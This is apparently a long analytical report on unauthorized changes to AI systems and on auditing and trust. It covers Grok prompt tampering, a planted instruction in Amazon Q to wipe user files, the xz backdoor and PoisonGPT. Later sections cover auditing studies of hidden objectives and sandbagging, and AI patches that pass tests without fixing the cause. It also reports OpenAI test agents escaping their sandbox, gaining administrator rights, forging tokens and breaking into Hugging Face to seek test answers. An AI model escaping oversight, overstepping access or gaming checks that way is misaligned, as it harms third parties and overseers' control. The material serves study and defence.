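At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began answering unrelated questions by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute. These included questions about the streaming service HBO, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such an answer after posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true.

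Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbots normally vary their replies and these kept making the same points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear much more often than intended. Without that mistake, the change might have lasted far longer, because users could easily have attributed the answers to Grok's training if they had appeared only in response to questions about South Africa.

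xAI fixed the prompt the same day and explained itself late on May 15. Its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, admitted that someone had circumvented the company's code review. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they did it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't disclose what happened to the staff involved. Grok itself told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt, so its reply isn't evidence.

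xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise suggests that staff had been required to get changes reviewed, but that the server accepted unreviewed changes.

### What the published prompts revealed

The GitHub repository came close to the read-but-not-write idea. Anyone could read the prompts and, under an open source license, copy and alter them, but only xAI could change the ones Grok used. Readers immediately learned, for example, that xAI told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

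Within two months, the arrangement failed to prevent a serious incident. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The company traced the problem to an update that it had begun at about 11 p.m. on July 7. According to xAI's statement, which the website *groks instructies* reproduces, the update was active for 16 hours and let old code, separate from the underlying language model, make Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

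xAI didn't describe this change as unauthorized. The company's own staff had made it, so tighter control over who could edit the prompt would not have helped. Better testing might have.

The prompts xAI published for Grok left out some of the instructions Grok received. A few days before the offensive replies began, xAI had added a line to the published prompts telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists who had seen the line on GitHub suspected it was the cause, and xAI removed it on July 8. But xAI's later explanation blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that this instruction had never appeared in them.

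Willison also pointed out that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use. Automatic publication would have helped in May too, because users could have read the unauthorized instruction as soon as Grok began following it. With manual publication, anyone who gets around the review can leave the public file unchanged.

Some behavior doesn't come from the system prompt. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel, abortion or immigration. The Decoder reported that the official system prompt contained no instruction to do this. The published prompts were more useful for following xAI's fix. Willison (2025) could read the new instructions for Grok to give its own reasoned view and see that xAI later reworded one of them.

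xAI kept the repository going for a while. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regular releases covering Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, while Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. By the end of May 2026, however, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks activity on GitHub, showed that the last change was six months old and rated the repository inactive.

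xAI has released new models since then, and it's unlikely that all of them use instructions from 2025, although a prompt could stay the same for six months. The hidden text that Parikh detected through Grok 4.7's billing records may include newer instructions. Readers therefore can't assume that the GitHub files describe the current Grok.

### A stranger's instruction in Amazon Q

Both unauthorized changes to Grok apparently came from inside the company. In July 2025 an outsider changed an official Amazon extension that adds Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly a million installations. Amazon develops it in a public GitHub repository, where anyone may propose changes but only Amazon's staff should be able to accept them.

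On July 13 a hacker added an instruction to the repository for the assistant to erase the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon included the change in an official release on July 17. It later explained that the hacker had obtained an access token held by its automated build system, and that the token had broader rights than the system needed. The repository therefore treated the change as coming from an authorized account.

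Outside researchers alerted Amazon on July 23, six days after the release. The company revoked the token, removed the code and issued a clean version. Amazon said a mistake in the code had stopped the instruction from running and no customer's files were affected. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that the flaw was deliberate and the aim was to embarrass Amazon, which would mean customers were safe only because the hacker chose not to harm them.

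The instruction was in plain English in a public repository for ten days, and Amazon's staff released it without noticing. The public repository helped afterward, because outsiders could find the exact change, its date and the version that contained it. But accepting proposals from strangers also gave the hacker a way to reach the build system, so a company that develops in public has to prevent the machines that process proposals from accessing any credentials that can approve them.

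### The patient newcomer in xz

In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in xz, a file compression program included in most versions of Linux. Unlike the hacker who used a stolen token to change Amazon Q, this person had been given permission to change the program. xz isn't an AI system, but AI developers rely on the same kind of volunteer-run software and use the same methods to decide who may change software.

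In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to xz. The project had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had spoken openly about his mental health and lack of time. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. By early 2023 Jia Tan could accept changes and publish releases.

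On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the machine's remote login service. The release's signature was valid because Jia Tan was by then entitled to sign releases. A rule requiring a second person's approval might have helped, but a project with two active maintainers, one of them exhausted, can hardly enforce such a rule.

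Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

xz was open source throughout, and reading the public code would not easily have revealed the attack. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful program in what looked like damaged sample files for testing, which people can't read as text. The script that activated it was missing from the public repository and appeared only in the packaged release. A comparison of the two would have shown the extra script, but release packages often contained generated files of that kind. Once Freund was suspicious, openness helped a great deal, because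 he could take the software apart without anyone's permission.

An attacker in Jia Tan's position would have an easier time with an AI model. Reviewers of xz could ask why a compression program needed new unreadable files, but unreadable changes are normal whenever developers retrain a model. Changing the values of the weights also doesn't normally make a model slower, so there would be no slowdown like the one that led Freund to the backdoor.

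### A near-identical name

An attacker can also leave the official copy alone and get people to download a different one. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its staff edited GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it would answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. On other questions, the edited model behaved almost exactly like the original, and its accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed by 0.1 percentage points.

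Mithril Security uploaded its altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in EleutherAI. This did not involve a failure of EleutherAI's access controls, because anyone could open an account and choose that name. Mithril Security itself announced the experiment, and Hugging Face then disabled the copy. The company had a commercial reason to publicize the danger, because it was developing a product to prove where models come from. The demonstration is still credible because it used a published editing method and a freely available model.

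The original weights made checking simple because the two files had different hashes. But people who don't notice a missing letter have no reason to compare the files. A signature helps them only if their software checks that the expected account signed the model and rejects it otherwise.

Look-alike uploads have continued. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes one that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool in May 2026 and stole passwords and other credentials from people who ran its loading script. The attack didn't require changing any model's weights.

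### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face itself could have been far more serious, since the site hosts many developers' original files. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got into its internal systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Both were running as agents, meaning they could plan and carry out actions on a computer without a person approving each step.

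OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws. The test ran in an isolated environment, but the models could fetch software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server, then inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions.

OpenAI staff had already missed warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

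At Hugging Face, the intruders used account credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters (groups of servers managed together). An old configuration mistake helped them by giving a shared internal account administrator rights that it should never have received, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

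Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with detecting the attack. Several security tools had picked up signs of it, but nobody connected those signs while the agents were spreading. The last recorded action came on July 13, after the security team cut off network access. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

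### Could the agents have altered hosted models?

Some official models could almost certainly have been changed without permission. One agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. Anyone with such a credential can normally replace files, including weights, in the repositories that the account controls. It is unclear how many people used models from those 14 accounts.

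It is less clear whether the agents could have changed models belonging to other users. They obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign internal access tokens, forged a token with it and downloaded a private file from a user's account. They could have changed other users' models if the site would also have accepted forged tokens for uploads. They also had working credentials for some of Hugging Face's cloud storage, but these may not have given access to the area that holds the model weights.

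The agents also tried part of another route, which was to change Hugging Face's own software. They modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal, which started an automated test. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached a release. OpenAI's report describes this change, but according to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes. The two accounts are consistent if the review counted only changes that remained.

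Nothing suggests that the agents altered any hosted weights. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were looking for answers to a test, and changing someone's model would not have provided any. A hostile government with the same access might have wanted to change models.

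Hugging Face has stronger evidence that its software was not tampered with than it has for its models. It compared published packages with their expected hashes and declared them clean. For public models, its first disclosure reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Developers can determine whether their own models were changed by comparing the hosted files with hashes they recorded before July 9. A signature made with a key kept outside Hugging Face would also work.

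Signatures also have to be checked properly. In June, OpenAI's package server accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and issued a valid token in return. In July, an agent got the same server to store the agent's own software image under the name of a trusted image, much as PoisonGPT used a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine ran the agent's image.

### The cases compared

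| Case | Who made the change | What failed | How people noticed | How long it lasted | Did published code or prompts help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | No second person had to approve | Users saw the instruction | Briefly | Yes, Grok revealed its prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Probably an employee | Code review | Replies were off topic | Less than a day | No, xAI had not yet published the prompts |
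| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, with permission | Testing | Replies were offensive | 16 hours | Little, the file was incomplete |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An outsider with a stolen token | Limits on the token, then release checks | Outside researchers reported it | Six days after release | Only in tracing the change |
| xz, 2024 | A maintainer | Vetting of the maintainer | Logins were slow | Five weeks after release | Mainly in the investigation |
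| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Researchers, on their own copy | Nothing at EleutherAI; users had to check the name | The researchers announced it | Until Hugging Face disabled it | Yes, for anyone who compared hashes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents with exposed and stolen credentials | Isolation at OpenAI, access limits at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring | About two days inside Hugging Face | No known change to weights; hashes helped check packages |

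The attackers already had permission to make changes, stole it, exploited software that failed to check for it, or worked where it wasn't required. None of them needed to break the mathematics behind digital signatures. Publication did not prevent any of the changes, but it often shortened the investigation.

### Changes that nobody reported

The table includes only incidents that were discovered, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. Most of these changes were easy to notice or had a side effect that exposed them. Suppose people notice 90 percent of clumsy changes but only 10 percent of subtle ones. A record of nine clumsy changes and one subtle change would then mean that there had been ten of each. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the record almost certainly makes unauthorized changes look clumsier than they are.

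Counting known incidents can't show whether open projects are less secure than closed ones, because a company that keeps its prompts and code secret can reverse an unauthorized change and tell no one. xAI explained its May 2025 incident after users had spent a day posting screenshots. In open projects, anyone can examine the public record, such as the change to Amazon Q or the years of messages between Jia Tan and the maintainer of xz.

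The quality of the evidence also varies. OpenAI and Hugging Face began investigating separately, and OpenAI found files containing credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen and replaced. Their accounts therefore support each other, although both companies have an interest in how the incident looks. For the Grok change of May 2025, xAI is the only source on how someone got past its review, and it has published no details that an outsider could check.

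## Whether openness helps outsiders find faults, and whether it raises trust

Publishing a system makes it more trustworthy only if outsiders find its faults and somebody fixes them. Publishing may also raise trust, meaning that people rely on the system more readily once they know it is open. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and the findings on one don't match the findings on the other.

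### A contest to find a hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had given a chatbot a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach the chatbot that reward models have dozens of odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy those preferences even when users wouldn't want that, and to hide this when asked.

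The three teams with the weights and training data all found the model's hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, which contained the invented documents, and tried prompts designed to elicit information the model would normally withhold. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label.

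Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The winners had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the contest which mattered more. The result supports publishing training data at least as strongly as publishing weights, but most open-weight models are released without their training data.

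### Does access to the weights help?

Later tests compared methods that read a model's internal activity with methods that use only its answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

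With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another model to write many varied text openings and had the suspect model continue them, without the markers that normally show whose turn it is in a chat. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest group, partly because the agent followed false leads.

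Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective method was to begin the model's reply with the first words of a confession and let the model finish the sentence. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

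These tests understate what publishing the weights gives an auditor. Cywiński and colleagues note that some of their answers-only methods go beyond what standard services offer. A commercial chatbot service may not let customers write the start of the model's reply, and it seldom lets them remove the turn markers or have the model write the user's side of a conversation. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use all of these methods.

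Tools for reading internal activity are also improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The trained model matched or beat the best answers-only methods on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), changing internal activity often exposed substantial bias in models whose answers had shown little. Answers-only audits depend heavily on what a model reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested medical chatbots with planted biases, such audits succeeded more often when a model stated its bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79).

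### Auditing by retraining

Britain's AISI ran a harder contest on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and measuring internal activity. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and caught only one of the two sandbaggers.

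The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because this training sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the technique more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Their sandbaggers had been trained directly to hide an ability, and a model that learned to sandbag another way might respond differently.

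This result is a problem for proposals that would let people read a model but not change it. The most useful auditing method in the contest was changing a copy of the model. A lock that made fine-tuning fail would have prevented the auditors from using that method, and a license that banned modification would have made it unlawful without special permission.

These contests don't rule out that a determined developer could hide something. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Some backdoors are also provably undetectable. Access to the weights gives auditors more ways to search, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has nothing hidden in it.

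### Small models can be audited through questions

A model that scores welfare applications is far simpler than a chatbot, and access to the weights seems to matter less for such simple models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using records from a large trial, and then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay in treatment. The flaws were large. For instance, a patient with a 50 percent risk in an underestimated group got a score of about 27 percent.

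OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. It could only submit invented patients and receive the predictions, and it wasn't told that the models had planted flaws. A simple program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for. They also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unaltered neural networks. Its descriptions of these networks then reproduced 95.1 percent of the variation in their predictions on average, compared with 94.7 percent when it could only submit invented patients.

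The audits also produced many reports of little value. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to count, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A city that invited such audits would have to pay someone to sort the results.

Even an accurate description of a model doesn't show whether the model is right about people. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, but only 11 percent held for later patients, compared with 6 percent for pairs of factors chosen at random. Similarly, knowing how Amsterdam's model computed its scores was not enough to tell whom it would wrongly flag.

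### Swiss Post's voting system

The strongest case for publishing code comes from elections. In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new online voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl, as federal rules required. Readers had to register and accept conditions. Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack a running copy for four weeks. None of the roughly 3,200 people who signed up got into the electronic ballot box, but people who read the code found serious faults.

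Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported the first serious flaw in March. To protect secrecy, the system's servers shuffled the encrypted votes and encrypted them again, so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each server then had to prove that it hadn't changed any votes. The proof relied on commitments, which are supposed to fix a number without revealing it. A commitment to the number m has the form

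c = gʳ · hᵐ

where g and h are public and r is random. This works only if nobody knows the number x for which h = gˣ. Anyone who does can rewrite the commitment as g^(r + x·m) and later claim a different m, as long as r + x·m stays the same. If x = 3, a commitment made with m = 4 and r = 10 gives 10 + 12 = 22. The holder of x can claim that it was m = 6 and r = 4 all along, since 4 + 18 is also 22.

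Scytl's software let the shuffling server choose these public numbers without showing that it didn't know x. Someone who controlled the server could therefore have replaced votes and produced a proof that looked valid. Swiss Post answered, correctly, that an attacker would have needed control of its secure systems and help from insiders, but the proof was meant to ensure that voters didn't have to trust those insiders.

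Two more flaws followed within weeks. One would have let an attacker turn valid votes into nonsense without verification detecting it. The other weakened the codes that voters used to check their votes, and it also affected an older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the vote in May 2019. It later developed a new system and began publishing its code in 2021, and three cantons resumed online voting in 2023.

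Publication brought in extra readers, and it also forced a complete repair of a flaw that private review had already found, because outsiders could now describe it in public. Swiss Post admitted that someone had identified this first flaw in 2017 and that Scytl hadn't fully corrected it. The hackers failed in the intrusion test, so if Swiss Post had relied on that test alone, it could have announced that thousands of experts had found nothing serious.

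### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Most published code has hardly any expert readers, but AI models can now check it for flaws. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open source projects and keeps a public record of them.

According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the company's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent) as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had released fixes for 629.

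The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity used Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 findings remained after he removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported. The number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

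KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published on a German technology site, compares the two counts. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic is neutral, because VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

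Maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws by the lower count and 12 percent by the higher one. The trend is less bleak than VulnCheck suggests. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, or 6 percent, according to a dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved on its security mailing list. By the higher count, that share has since doubled while the number of reports has tripled. Many reports are also recent, so maintainers have had little time to act on them. But the number of reported flaws without a fix has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

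Part of the problem is the quality of the reports. The 94.2 percent figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 such reports by early November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and still had nine to assess. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many.

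Human attention is scarce both for checking reported flaws and for repairing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's own capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. AI can't yet take over the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

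The old claim that enough readers make every bug easy to find has therefore become more plausible, but finding a bug protects users only once someone fixes it. Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw for a period so that maintainers can act first, but an attacker with a similar model can still find the flaw in the public code. This seems rare so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic, though it can count only attacks that somebody noticed.

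### Closing the code

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code after five years as open source. *Cal.com goes closed source* gives security as the only reason, saying that AI has made it much easier to find flaws that once took a skilled hacker a long time to find. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open source code to "handing out the blueprint to a bank vault", according to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*.

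The decision makes some sense for a company that runs its software on its own servers, where attackers can only send requests. AI also weakens one of the arguments against closing code. Anderson's symmetry argument depends on a company being unable to match the testing that outsiders do for free, but a company can now pay for extensive AI testing and keep the code to itself.

Cal.com can't withdraw code that is already public by closing its source. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* reports that the old code remains available under the MIT license as Cal.diy, a separate version for hobbyists. Outsiders can still inspect that code for any flaws the two versions share. Customers also have to take the company's word that it looks for flaws and fixes them.

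Supporters of open source answer that AI helps defenders too. Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale discussed the subject on stage with Cal.com's chief executive a month after the closure. In his blog post introducing the transcript, apenwarr (2026), *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, Pennarun expects AI to write fixes faster than people can review them, and proposes that AI review them too. The tests of AI-written repairs suggest that this is premature for serious flaws.

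The Swiss case is a strong argument against public bodies closing their code. Secrecy would have protected the voting system, but it would also have hidden the fact that Scytl's repair was unfinished. A city could instead use AI to scan its model's code for faults, fix what it finds, and then publish the code.

### What makes people trust an algorithm

Whether publication raises trust is a separate question from whether it helps outsiders find faults, because most people will never read the code. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy people think it is. Experiments on transparency nearly always measure what people think.

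*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) separated two things that people often call transparency: accessibility, which means that outsiders can examine the algorithm, and explainability, which means that the person affected learns why it reached its decision. Each participant read about a public authority either refusing someone a visa or suspecting someone of welfare fraud.

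Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than opening the algorithm. Some of that effect extended to trust in the official who made the decision. The results differed between the two scenarios, so they may not apply to every kind of decision. Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that access alone isn't enough to earn citizens' trust.

A Chinese team repeated the study in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in 2025 and confirmed that explanations raise trust, but found that access to the algorithm still mattered. FORRT's catalog of repeated studies therefore records the outcome as "mixed". Whether opening the algorithm helps may depend on the country.

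Two Dutch experiments suggest that the content of an explanation hardly matters to trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants learned how the system worked, the reason for its advice, or both. Every version of the explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted. The findings suggest that people respond to seeing the government make an effort to explain.

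Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

These experiments varied what people learned about an algorithm but not its quality, so they can't show whether openness helps people trust good systems and distrust bad ones, which is what a trustworthy public service needs. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a sound algorithm and others a faulty one, each with and without an explanation. If explanations raised trust equally in both, they would do harm in the faulty case.

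### When trust and trustworthiness part

The two bodies of evidence concern different people. A handful of experts find the faults, while trust depends on the many who never look.

| Measure | Does it improve the system? | Does it raise trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing code, weights or data | Yes, if skilled people examine them and someone makes repairs | Less than an explanation in the Dutch study; it mattered in the Chinese one |
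| Explaining a decision to the person affected | Only if the explanation exposes mistakes that someone then corrects | Yes, in both countries |
| Letting people know that an explanation exists | No | It can, even among people who don't read it |

Publication improves a system without raising trust when experts find faults that the public never hears about, as with most repairs to open source software. If the faults make headlines, publication may even lower trust for a time. Swiss voters had good reason to trust online voting less in the spring of 2019, although publication had just made a rigged election less likely. A city that judged openness by opinion polls might conclude that publishing a flawed model had been a mistake.

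Trust in a model can rise even if the model hasn't improved, when people take openness as a sign of quality and nobody checks what was published. A repository that no expert reads can have this effect, and so can a file that omits part of what is running, as the prompts xAI published for Grok did. A long list of reported flaws can also reassure people who don't ask how many haven't been fixed.

Explanations carry a similar risk, but they can also reveal errors that published code can't. An applicant who learns that a high score came from an incorrect address can have the address corrected, and no outside expert could have found that error in the weights. But explanations don't make people reliable checkers. In *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020), even experienced participants did not notice every mistake an algorithm made, and being able to trace its decisions wasn't enough to prevent wrong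 ones.

In an Australian case, trust and quality rose together. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes in New South Wales, had automated its orders to take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2 percent succeeded. Complaints surged, and the state's ombudsman found that removing human judgment was unlawful. In 2018 the agency introduced a model that uses more than 20 attributes, such as age and the amount owed, to identify people who may be too vulnerable to pay. For those people, the model stops the automatic collection, and a caseworker contacts them and decides what to do.

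Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, attribute the system's wide acceptance to six things. One is what they call radical honesty, and the others include thorough testing, advice from varied groups, concern for the people affected and human discretion over decisions. Most of these changed how the service treated people, not only what it disclosed. They relied on documents and on interviews with the people who built, ran and oversaw the system and with representatives of affected citizens. The debtors themselves might have given a less favorable account.

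## How the remaining failures compare with those of human institutions

Some errors, abuses and break-ins will remain even with all the controls described so far in place. Reviewers approve bad changes, auditors miss hidden behavior, and intruders steal credentials. But the officials an AI system would assist or replace also make mistakes, take bribes and misuse their access. A system with imperfect controls could therefore still be better than the office that does the job now.

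### Two standards

One known way to corrupt a system is enough to reject it if the system must never fail, but not if it only has to do no more harm than the people it replaces in the present institution.

The stricter standard is right for claims of certainty. If a developer says nobody can alter a model, a single successful attack refutes the claim. But the standard is useless for choosing between institutions, because no office run by people would meet it either. The weaker standard can be used to choose between them, but a system that replaces a corrupt office can meet it easily, and the result depends on how the comparison is made.

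A fair comparison must give the officials and the model the same cases, information and exposure to people who want to cheat. It must use one definition of error and put equal effort into finding errors on both sides. That last condition is hard to meet because a computer can record every score a model gives, while an official who takes a bribe tries to leave no trace. A count of known failures may therefore understate the officials' failures. The comparison must also include the people who build, update and run the model, because they can take bribes too.

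Errors that somebody later corrects should count for less. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 500 of 10,000 applications and a model wrongly refuses 400. Suppose also that appeals reverse 60 percent of the officials' errors but only 20 percent of the model's, because appeal boards defer to the computer. The model then does more harm despite making fewer mistakes, since 320 people lose out under the model and 200 under the officials.

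### Judges and language models given the same cases

Some of the best-controlled comparisons come from law, where researchers can give a model the same file that judges received. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman was badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

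The experiment assigned about a fifth of the judges to a hypothetical court in Wyoming, where courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. It assigned the others to one in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where both people had lived. The materials also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

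The judges followed the law 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well. Older models ranged from 50 percent for GPT-4.1 to 92 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judges' decisions were skewed against applying the Kansas cap. Only 31 percent of them applied it, although the law required it in 46 percent of their cases. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman full compensation. If so, whether they failed depends on what judges are supposed to do. Legal realists hold that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law may develop better because they do.

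The choice of definition changes the size of the gap. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 percent of the time and South Dakota's looser standard about 45 percent. Their overall rate is closer to the second figure because about four in five of them sat in South Dakota. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard allows more than one answer, so some departures from it may not have been errors. In Wyoming, where the law is clear, GPT-5's lead shrinks to about 23 percentage points, which is still large but rests on only about 13 judges.

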